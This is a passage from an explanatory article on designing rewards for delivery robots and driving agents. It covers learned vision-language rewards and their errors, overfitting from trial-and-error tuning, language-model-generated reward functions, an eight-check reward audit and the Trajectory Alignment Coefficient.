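The table compares the paper's policy with an earlier version that uses only fixed sentences (VLM-RL) and with a policy trained on a hand-written reward that favours smooth driving (ChatScene-PPO). The figures are averages over three training runs.

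| Measure | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL | ChatScene-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, new routes in the training town | 57% | 40% | 40% |
| Collisions per episode, same routes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Speed at collision, same routes | 1.75 km/h | 10.09 km/h | 6.05 km/h |
| Success, four unfamiliar towns | 5.8% | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Speed at collision, four unfamiliar towns | 4.93 km/h | 11.04 km/h | 10.84 km/h |

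In the training town, the new policy collides more often than VLM-RL but at lower speeds. In unfamiliar towns it still collides at lower speeds, but it completes fewer routes than the policy with the hand-written reward. The tests in the training town used only ten routes, and results varied widely between runs.

Huang and colleagues also removed the collision penalty to test whether the learned score could keep people safe by itself. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist then neither incurred a penalty nor ended the episode. Their policy hit an average of 476 of them during training, compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for ChatScene-PPO. At the end of training, about 27% of its recent episodes still included at least one such collision. These results suggest that the score helps somewhat but the car still needs the penalty, although Huang and colleagues present them as evidence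 that the car can learn safety from the score alone.

Asking for more judgements didn't help either. When the larger model assessed every frame instead of only those with a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, success fell from 57% to 30% and collisions rose from 0.20 to 0.50 per episode. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to false warnings on clear roads and scoring delays. False warnings are harmful because a score of 0 sets the target speed to zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward. The version without the filter was trained only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

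### How often the judges are wrong

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of real robots, mostly arms handling objects. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and the team compared these ratings with ones that people had checked. The best model, which the team had trained for this task, was off by 0.665 levels on average, and the worst by 1.607. Accuracy also depended heavily on the setting, with GPT-5's average error ranging from 0.28 on one set of recordings to 1.37 on another.

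The team then trained a real robot arm with rewards from different judges and tested each resulting policy 20 times on each of two tasks.

| Source of the reward | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| The team's own model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, had an average error of 0.906 levels, only about a quarter of a level worse than the team's model, but it was much less useful for training. In simulation, too, more accurate judges generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

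A judge can have a low average error and still make the mistakes that matter most for safety. If 1% of recordings show a collision and the judge rates every one of them 5 instead of 1, its average error rises by only 0.04 levels.

The wording of the task can also change the score. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave models the same recording with several descriptions of the same goal. One model gave a robot 1 out of 5 when the instruction was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 when it began "After picking radish". The researchers counted the recordings that received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5).

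| Model | Synonyms swapped | Action reworded as a result, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% |
| Lee and colleagues' smaller reward model | 3% | 9% |

Models trained specifically to score robots were reliably more consistent, but larger models were not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have had an advantage because it was one of three models used to check whether rewordings kept the original meaning, and the test excluded any rewording it marked as changing the goal.

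Training makes such errors worse because it reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to assemble a nut, and the judge sometimes reported success too early. The trained policy exploited these mistakes to score highly without ever completing the task. *VLAW* (2026) also found that a judge was too optimistic when it could answer only yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false successes in a sample of 40 hand-labelled recordings, but a policy can still learn to produce the ones that remain.

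Some researchers limit how they use vision-language models to judge behaviour. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) argues that these models are useful for coarse judgements, but their scores are too inconsistent from one moment to the next to reward every step. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the model's choices between trajectories, which avoids adding a separate reward model's errors to those of the vision-language model.

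### Whether to rely on a learned reward for safety

The best argument for learning a reward is that important differences in driving can be easy to see but hard to measure. Huang and colleagues compare a pedestrian standing at the roadside with one stepping into the road. Both may be the same distance from the car, but a driver would respond to them very differently. Like a near-miss penalty, a learned reward can also signal danger to the robot before contact.

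The main difficulty is that the events that matter most are rare. Suppose one delivery in 10,000 includes a close call with a child. A set of 1,000 comparisons covers 2,000 deliveries and has an 82% chance of including no such close call. Demonstrations also tend to lack close calls, since a careful operator avoids them. Lee and colleagues found that large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes. In their experiments, leaving extra examples of failure out of a model's training raised its average error from 0.845 to 1.450 levels.

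Designers can create some of the missing examples. Lee and colleagues cut successful recordings short or paired them with a different instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. This works well for unfinished tasks, but neither technique can add a collision to a video that doesn't contain one. The designer has to think of the collision first, then stage or simulate it.

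Checking a reward takes less knowledge than writing one, so a team can test a learned reward even if it couldn't have specified the right penalties itself. People who couldn't define considerate driving can still say which of two staged trips is worse, and a tester can see whether the learned reward agrees. However, agreement on 500 staged trips doesn't guarantee agreement on the next one. With a written formula, by contrast, a designer can work out the indifference point for every value of C in one line of algebra.

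Hand-written rewards have a poor record too. Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested ranked a crash above staying parked, although anyone could have found the error by reading the formulas. It makes sense to combine the two kinds of reward, with written penalties for collisions and other harms that everyone can name, and a learned score for matters such as courtesy.

The collision penalty still has to be large enough relative to the learned score. If the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second and the learned score gives up to 1 point for each, the robot can earn 5,000 points before crashing at the halfway mark. With a collision penalty of 1,000, it would still finish with 4,000 points, far more than the zero it would get for staying parked. A separate limit on collisions avoids this problem, however large the learned scores are.

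## Tuning rewards by trial and error, by hand and with language models

Most designers set the relative size of reward terms by trial and error. They write a weighted sum, train a policy, watch what it does, change a weight or add a term, and train again until they are satisfied. Booth and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. Of the driving teams that Knox and colleagues wrote to, eight explained how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted a weighted sum this way.

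A reward function is supposed to state the problem, so in principle a designer shouldn't change it to help one attempt at a solution. Knox and colleagues also raise the practical objection that a reward function tuned with one algorithm and a certain amount of training may work badly with a different algorithm or amount of training. They suspect that designers usually train longer on the final version than on the candidates they compared.

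Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. Let M be the true measure of success, D₁ the algorithm and settings the designer used, and D a wider range of algorithms and settings. A reward function r₁ is overfitted to D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ for which

E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁] and E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

In other words, r₁ gives better policies than r₂ under the designer's own settings and worse ones on average elsewhere.

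### The Hungry Thirsty experiments

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then stays thirsty until it drinks. The true objective is to be hungry on as few steps as possible.

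Every reward function in the study consists of four numbers, for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The true objective is therefore [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the combinations that obviously missed the task, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every state. They varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience changes the estimates.

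Neural-network algorithms were too slow to run with 5,196 reward functions, so the comparison between algorithms used 107 that experts had written by hand. For each pair of settings, the researchers ranked the reward functions by the agents' true success under each setting and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| What differed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
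| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, about 53.5% of pairs of reward functions rank in the same order under both settings, compared with 50% expected by chance. For example, the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger during training with γ = 0.8, and about 13,000 with γ = 0.99.

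The correlations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Each ranking is based on ten training runs per reward function, and chance differences between runs push the correlations towards zero. In one case, a reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When Booth and colleagues repeated that comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a large gap. The scores also add up success over all of training, so they depend on both how fast an agent learns and how good its final policy is. The final policy matters far more for a robot that trains in a simulator and then works on a pavement.

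### Thirty experts on a small grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could, choosing the reward function, algorithm and settings themselves. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average. Any of the available algorithms could learn directly from the true objective, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

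Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the best policy for the task in at least one layout. The researchers calculated the best policies directly instead of training agents, so a learning algorithm didn't cause these failures. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when the two were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only an easy layout could have seen the agent behave well and stopped testing.

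Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) overfit. One of them tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

This second figure is weaker evidence than the first. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward function they had discarded beat their final choice by at least 20,000 with any one of three standard algorithms, which is only four steps per episode over 5,000 training episodes. The test also did not take into account the algorithm the participant had chosen, so someone who simply picked a bad reward function would count as having overfitted.

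### Scoring states instead of sums

Booth and colleagues recorded what the participants said as they worked, and found a common cause of the invalid reward functions. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number that reflected its rank. But the algorithm maximises the sum of those numbers over time, and only 30% of participants said anything to suggest they had considered this.

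One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This led to the reward function [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid. If the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking, it is hungry but not thirsty and earns 0.3 points per step. If it goes to eat and is lucky enough not to become thirsty on the way, the trip looks roughly like this:

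| Part of the trip | Steps | Points per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | about 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 28 | | 3.7 |

Staying at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4 points, so the best policy is never to eat. Under the true objective, the trip to eat is worth 10 points and drinking is worth nothing. One participant said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for that state.

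A designer could make the same mistake with the delivery robot. They might reasonably think that having delivered the meal is best, carrying it along the pavement is good, and being off the pavement is bad. Suppose these are worth 100 points once, 0.5 points per second and −1 point per second. Although the designer has ranked the states correctly, a robot that delivers the meal after 1,000 seconds earns only 600 points, while one that carries it up and down the pavement until a 2,000-second limit earns 1,000.

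The percentages from Hungry Thirsty are weak evidence about professional robotics teams, who work for months on a task they know well. Booth and colleagues note that they studied only one domain, where the true measure of success was easy to write down. But designers can confuse the value of a state with the value of a whole trip outside the grid too, and a robot's reward function gives them more room to do so. The guide robot Milo's has 14 terms, while Hungry Thirsty's has four numbers. Robot tasks are also harder to learn without shaping, so their designers have a stronger reason to add terms than the study's participants did. The driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked look like the same mistake, with each metre of progress scored as good without a check on the total for the trip.

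### Language models in the loop

A language model can also run the loop. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of a simulator, and asked it for reward functions written as computer code. Each round has four steps:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each.
3. A fixed measure of success, called the fitness function F, scores the policies.
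4. The language model receives the best reward function, with a record of how F and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran a five-round search five times, generating up to 400 reward functions. Without feedback on the separate reward terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

On 83% of 29 simulated tasks, the resulting rewards beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. However, Ma and colleagues used F both to select the winning rewards and to make the final comparison, and they scored each policy by its highest value at any of ten checkpoints during training. The result shows that the search is good at raising F, but they acknowledge that F may not match what people want. When a person described in words how a simulated humanoid should run, the language model wrote a reward that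 produced a slightly slower gait. A large majority of 20 people preferred this gait to the one that scored best on F.

The problem became more obvious on a real robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a policy can often score higher in simulation by straining the robot's motors or moving unnaturally. Choosing rewards by simulated score therefore favours reward functions without safety terms. They prompted the language model to include terms for stability and smooth movement. They also had it choose how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training, so that the policy would cope with differences between the simulator and reality. They then tested a four-legged robot on a 5 m track, with a target speed of 2 m/s.

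| How the team obtained the reward and the variation in physics | Average speed on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Both written by people | 1.32 m/s |
| Eureka reward, no variation | 0 m/s |
| DrEureka reward, no variation | 1.21 m/s |
| DrEureka reward and variation, average of 16 policies | 1.66 m/s |
| DrEureka reward and variation, best policy | 1.83 m/s |

The second and third rows both lack variation in the physics, so the reward function seems to explain most of the difference between them. But the comparison may rest on only one generated reward of each kind, and another attempt by Eureka might have produced one that made the robot walk. The added "safety" terms protect only the robot's motors and balance, not a person standing on the track.

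Ma and colleagues could not tell in simulation which of the 16 policies would work best, so they ran them all on the robot. That is reasonable with a small robot in a laboratory, but a company could not responsibly test 16 delivery robots among pedestrians to find out which one was safe.

### Faults in generated rewards

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why rewards written by language models fail, using rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid puzzles and simulated robots. The puzzle rewards had two recurring faults. Some contained mistakes about how the simulator worked, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. In others, small rewards for every step outweighed the reward for finishing. One reward function gave 0.02 points for each move forward in a puzzle where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach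 a goal. The agent walked in circles, much as the simulated cyclist of 1998 had done around its starting point, and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time.

The table gives the success rate at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. The language model produced the revised version after up to three short training runs with feedback.

| Puzzle | No shaping | Model's first attempt | Revised version | Written by hand |
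|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a gap in lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Key, door and goal, 8 × 8 grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Corridor with a locked door | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

Generated rewards helped greatly where the agent would otherwise almost never reach the goal. But on the lava puzzle, the one with an obvious hazard, the agent did worse with them than without reward shaping.

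Wang and colleagues are cautious about how much the feedback contributes. In a further test, they compared a single attempt with the revised version, using three language models on two puzzles. Both versions started from a full description of the simulator and the same warnings about common faults. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. A good description also removed the misunderstandings about the simulator. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the language model in advance what to avoid.

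Automatic detection of reward hacking also proved unreliable. The system warned the language model whenever the average return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Switching this warning off raised the success rate on the corridor puzzle from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the model to rewrite reward functions that were working. Each figure comes from only three runs, and success on this puzzle varied widely.

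In the key and door puzzle, differences between the reward functions the language model wrote accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty range 66% to 100%). The same prompt can thus produce an excellent reward function one time and a useless one the next, so a team that checks one learns little about the next, even from the same model.

Comparing candidate reward functions early in training is also risky. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained policy several times, trained each copy briefly on a different reward function, and compared the results. While the policy was still poor at opening a cabinet with a simulated robot arm, the ranking was either unstable or favoured a reward that gave frequent hints. Later in training, a reward closer to the task consistently ranked first. A designer who tested candidates in short runs to save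 time could have discarded the better reward.

Starting with the hints and then switching to the task reward gave a peak success rate of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for training on the task reward throughout. By the end of training, the two rates had fallen to 0.163 and 0.022. Results varied a lot between the eight runs, and Wu and colleagues found no switching schedule that suited every set of generated rewards. But the drop from the peak shows that scoring policies by their best checkpoint, as Eureka did, can overstate how well they perform at the end of training.

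Both studies took place entirely in simulation. They give good evidence that agents can exploit generated rewards, but they don't estimate how often a robot trained this way would hurt someone.

### The measure of success becomes the specification

An automated search keeps whichever reward function leads to the highest F, regardless of the terms in that function. F therefore takes over the reward function's intended role of specifying the desired behavior, and the final policy inherits F's omissions.

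Suppose a team scores delivery robots by the share of meals that arrive on time without a collision. One generated reward penalizes near misses and produces a cautious robot that is on time for 97% of its trips and collides once in 10,000. Another lacks this penalty and produces a robot that is on time for 98% of its trips and collides once in 1,000. The first scores about 97.0% and the second about 97.9%, so the search keeps the robot that collides ten times as often. More testing wouldn't help, because F penalizes a collision no more than a late meal. The designer faces the problem of choosing C again but may not notice it, because F looks like a test result and has no visible weights.

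The same weakness affects a study that reported safer driving. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, had a language model revise rewards for a simulated car. They counted a drive as a success if the car avoided collisions for 40 decisions. The success rate was on average 22% higher than with the simulator's hand-written reward. But a car that tailgates or makes others brake hard still counts as a success if it doesn't collide with anything.

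Han and colleagues also print an example of a revision, which changes how the reward function treats a crash. The earlier version took the lowest of three scores, for avoiding collisions, speed and lane, so a crash reduced the reward for that step to zero. The new version is a weighted sum:

r = 0.6 × collision score + 0.2 × speed score + 0.2 × lane score

Each score is at most 1, and the collision score falls almost to 0 in a crash. A car that crashes at a good speed in the right-hand lane now earns 0.4 points for that step. If a crash ends the drive, then over 40 steps a perfect drive earns 40 points, a car parked in the right-hand lane earns 32, and one that crashes on the 20th step earns 19.4. The indifference point is then about 0.61, so driving would score as well as parking even if 39% of drives ended in such a crash. An auditor could not see this in the success rate but could calculate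 it in a few minutes. The example may not be the version the search finally selected, and the simulator may not allow parking.

A person who tunes by hand also measures success somehow, often just by an impression of how the robot behaves. That impression is hard to reproduce, but it can include things nobody thought to write down. An engineer who sees a pedestrian jump out of the way will probably change the reward, even if every recorded number is good. An automated search takes such an event into account only if F or the written feedback covers it.

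### When trial and error is legitimate

Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error, one of which is tuning a shaping reward that is defined separately from the true reward. Shaping is part of the solution, so tuning it does not change the problem statement. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining one reward function to specify the task and another to suit the algorithm, with the second treated like any other setting.

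Automated searches fit this first case quite well. Eureka's fitness function, F, is fixed before the search begins, and the language model changes only the reward used for training. That is more disciplined than revising a single formula until the robot looks right, but it relies entirely on F to include the harms that matter and weigh them properly. F also scores trips, so Knox and colleagues' tests for reward functions apply to it too. A team that runs such a search should also test the winning policy on measures not used to select it.

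Tuning by trial and error is also legitimate when the robot's behaviour changes the designer's idea of the task. For example, a designer who sees the delivery robot trail half a metre behind someone for several minutes may add a penalty for following too closely, which corrects the statement of the problem. Lowering the collision penalty C from 1,000 to 150 because the robot stays in the depot is different, because nothing has shown that collisions matter less than the designer thought.

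Designers will often be unsure which kind of change they are making. It may help to ask whether they could justify the change to a pedestrian without mentioning training. They could justify the penalty for following too closely this way, but not the lower C. Designers can also compare reward functions before training anything, for example with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's.

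## Tests of the reward function itself

A reward function assigns a return to every possible trip, including trips no robot has learned to make. Designers can therefore describe some trips, calculate their returns and look for mistakes before training anything. Knox and colleagues developed this approach into a list of eight checks. The list can serve as a reward audit, which is a structured comparison of a reward function with the true objective.

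### Eight checks on a draft reward

Suppose a team drafts the following reward function for the delivery robot:

- 1 point for every 10 m driven towards the customer, with nothing deducted for driving back
- 0.02 points for every second spent in the middle of the pavement
- −40 points for a collision, which ends the trip
- a further −10 points if the collision cracks the robot's shell

The team's document doesn't mention a time limit, but the simulator stops each trip after 2,000 seconds. The returns below are undiscounted, as in the calculations by Knox and colleagues.

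| Check | What the auditor asks | Result for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no good argument that this is harmless? | Fault: forward metres and the middle of the pavement |
| 2. Preference order | Does the reward function reverse a ranking that people agree on? | Fault: hitting a pedestrian halfway returns 20, parking returns 0 |
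| 3. Risk tolerance | At what collision rate do driving and parking score the same? | Fault: driving scores higher at any rate |
| 4. Loopholes | Does a trained robot's bad habit increase its return? | Fault: driving in loops before delivering returns 190, direct delivery 120 |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Does the formula leave out anything people care about? | Warning: nothing on late meals, lawns or frightened pedestrians |
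| 6. Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Warning: a cracked shell counts as a collision and as damage |
| 7. Trial and error | Did anyone change the formula to make training work? | Warning: the team cut the collision penalty from 500 to 40 because the robot stayed parked |
| 8. Incomplete description | Are the discount factor, time step and ending conditions written down? | Warning: the document gives only the discount factor |

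Knox and colleagues treat a failure of any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward function, and a failure of any of the last four as a reason to investigate. For example, a missing term for lawns does no harm on a route without lawns. The shaping check is probably the least conclusive of the first four, because a term may leave the best policy unchanged even without a guarantee that it will. In this draft, the loophole check resolves that uncertainty for the forward-metres term.

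Fixing one fault can leave others. If the team raised the collision penalty to 200, a crash halfway would return −140 and the draft would pass the preference check. But the indifference point would then be only about 1.7 km per collision, and the robot would still gain reward by driving in loops.

Only the loophole check needs a trained policy. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving research they reviewed, and suggest that trial and error had already removed them. If someone has tuned a reward function until the robot looked right, passing this check is therefore weak evidence that the function is sound.

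### The corrected reward

The team rewrites the reward function so that it contains only outcomes:

- 100 points for delivering the meal, less 0.1 points for every second after 1,200 seconds
- −10,000,000 points for hitting a person or an animal
- the cost of repairing anything damaged, including the robot, at 20 points per dollar
- −1 point for every metre driven on grass or flower beds
- −2v² points for every second within 50 cm of anyone except the customer, where v is the robot's speed in m/s

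A separate shaping reward helps the robot learn. Its potential is 1 point for every 10 m from the depot and drops to zero whenever a trip ends. The document also states that a step lasts 100 ms, that the team scores policies without discounting, and that a trip ends on delivery, on a collision or after 2,000 seconds.

The table leaves out the shaping reward. It assumes that repairing the bollard and the robot costs $100 and that the robot keeps its distance from people on the trips without a collision.

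| Trip | Draft | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers directly after 1,000 seconds | 120 | 100 |
| Drives in loops, delivers just before the time limit | 190 | 20 |
| Drives in loops until time runs out | 140 | 0 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Hits a bollard at 500 m and cracks its shell | 10 | −2,000 |
| Hits a pedestrian at 500 m | 20 | −10,000,000 |

The corrected function requires about 100,000 km for every pedestrian hit but about 20 km for every bollard hit. The team should show both figures to the people affected and repeat the calculation for a busy street. If a normal delivery there includes ten seconds at full speed within 50 cm of people, it earns 80 points instead of 100, and the distance required per pedestrian hit rises to about 125,000 km.

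During training, the team can still raise the collision penalty gradually or use a limit instead. Neither changes the function that the team audits.

### Measuring agreement with people's choices

The preference check compares two trips at a time. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend it to many pairs and summarise the result in one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People first say which trip in each pair they prefer, or that they have no preference. The designer then ranks the same pairs by return and calculates

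σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y))

Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of rank agreement, is calculated from four counts of pairs. P is the number of pairs that people and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only for the people. Tau-b equals 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

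Suppose people rank the six trips in the table from best to worst as follows: direct delivery, late delivery, parking and fruitless looping (equally good), hitting the bollard, hitting the pedestrian. Six trips make 15 pairs. The draft agrees with people on nine pairs and disagrees on five. The remaining pair is parking and looping, which people rank equally but the draft does not. The draft's coefficient is therefore (9 − 5)/√(14 × 15), or about 0.28. The corrected function agrees with people on all 14 of the other pairs and also ranks parking and looping equally, so its coefficient is 1.

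A perfect score on these trips does not show whether the penalties are the right size. The corrected function would still score 1 if hitting a pedestrian lost only 3,000 points, because that would still be the worst of the six results. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, so ranking a pedestrian's injury as better than a dented bollard lowers it by the same amount as putting two deliveries in the wrong order.

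Adding gambles to the comparisons tests the size of the penalties. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that earns 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This order matches what people want, so the coefficient for the three outcomes is 1. They then add a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. It averages 4 points, so it ranks above the parked car, but most people would rather leave it parked. The two rankings now match on five of the six pairs, and the coefficient falls to 0.67. For the delivery robot, the gambles would need collision rates close to those the city might accept.

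Potential-based shaping can change the coefficient only when the two trips in a pair start from different places. Suppose a prompt delivery that starts 500 m along the route earns 100 points, and a late delivery from the depot earns 70. With the shaping reward included, the prompt delivery loses the 50 points of potential it started with, which leaves it with 50 points and ranks it below the late one.

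The number of trajectories people need to rank depends on the task. In Hungry Thirsty, the small grid world from the reward design experiments, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients based on 12 trajectories closely tracked those based on 1,200. They recommend choosing varied trajectories, for example by collecting them from agents partly trained on different reward functions.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and used a version of the coefficient to discard poor ones before training. They later tested how well this version predicted which of two reward functions would produce the preferred driver. It did comfortably better than guessing only with about 100 choices. Their main experiments had collected ten choices per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably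 contributed little to the results.

### Two small user studies

The 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven practitioners each saw pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, along with an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. With only this information, they picked the reward function that trained better agents in 65% of their choices. The share was 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. They also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient, at 1.96 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.19 without it.

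In place of an expert, the researchers used the true measure of success, both to generate the ranking and later to decide which reward function had trained better agents. A real expert would make mistakes and might overlook something, so 93% is probably optimistic. Participants took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant and did not include the time an expert would need to rank the trips.

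In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. After every change of weights, six participants saw the coefficient, which measures how well the reward function agrees with those choices. The other five did not see it, but both groups could see the return of each trajectory, so those five could in principle have worked out the agreement themselves.

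Agents trained on the final reward functions from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the group without it. Both averages are based on little data, as the individual results show.

| Group | Coefficient → share of successful landings, for each participant |
|---|---|
| With the coefficient | 0.81 → 99%; 0.76 → 100%; 0.75 → 60%; 0.73 → 17%; 0.62 → 100%; 0.42 → 0% |
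| Without it | 0.68 → 0%; 0.64 → 99%; 0.61 → 0%; 0.41 → 0%; 0.24 → 0% |

The whole 20% comes from one of the five people, and one more success would have raised the average to about 40%. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.08. The study therefore offers encouraging but weak evidence that the coefficient helps.

All three reward functions with a coefficient below 0.5 failed completely, including one that gave 20 points for crashing. The three at 0.75 or above did fairly well or very well. Between those values, success ranged from 0 to 100%, with no clear relation to the coefficient. A low coefficient therefore seems to be a good reason to reject a reward function, but a moderately high one is weak evidence that the function will work.

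### Training a reward on the same score

Participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, so the same researchers looked for a way to automate the work. An algorithm can't easily maximise the coefficient directly, because it stays constant under most small changes in the weights and then jumps when a pair changes order. Soft-TAC replaces the jumps with a smooth curve. It averages

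y·tanh(α·(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))

over all pairs, where y is 1 if the person preferred τ₁ and −1 if they preferred τ₂. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A pair that the reward function ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore adds almost 1, and one that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin adds almost −1. As α grows, the average approaches the ordinary coefficient for pairs without ties.

Most preference learning instead uses the Bradley–Terry model with a cross-entropy loss, which applies a strong correction to any pair that the reward function gets badly wrong. This distorts the result if the person's choice was a mistake. Soft-TAC corrects such pairs very little. If the learned reward puts the rejected trip 5 points ahead and α = 1, the correction from cross-entropy is more than 5,000 times as strong as the one from Soft-TAC.

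That helps with careless choices but could be dangerous with rare ones. If only one of 148 pairs shows the robot hitting a child, and the reward function initially ranks that pair badly wrong, Soft-TAC may treat the correct choice as a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues prove that mistaken choices don't change the best solution, provided each choice is more likely right than wrong and some available reward function fits all the correct ones. But the proof covers only the limit of very large α and doesn't guarantee that training will reach that solution.

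In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. Soft-TAC had a clearer advantage in Gran Turismo when the choices favoured faster laps, with its cars averaging 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy. When the choices favoured aggressive driving, both methods learned to give collisions almost no penalty. This matched the preferences, and a high coefficient would have confirmed the match.

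After a team trains a reward function on a set of choices, its coefficient on those choices mostly measures how well the training worked. The researchers also used the coefficient to decide when to stop training, which is reasonable but means it can no longer serve as a test. The same is true when a person adjusts weights 44 times while watching the score.

The team needs to test the reward on new choices, which should involve new trajectories. The lap-time data contained 1,429 pairs made from only 56 trajectories, which can form at most 1,540 pairs. If a team set aside a random tenth of such pairs, nearly every trajectory in the test would also have appeared in training. Testing with a different measure from the one used in training is safer still. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) trained rewards with another loss in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, then used the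 coefficient to compare them with the simulator's own rewards. Their method scored between 0.60 and 0.72 on three tasks and beat the alternatives on two of them.

### Distances between reward functions

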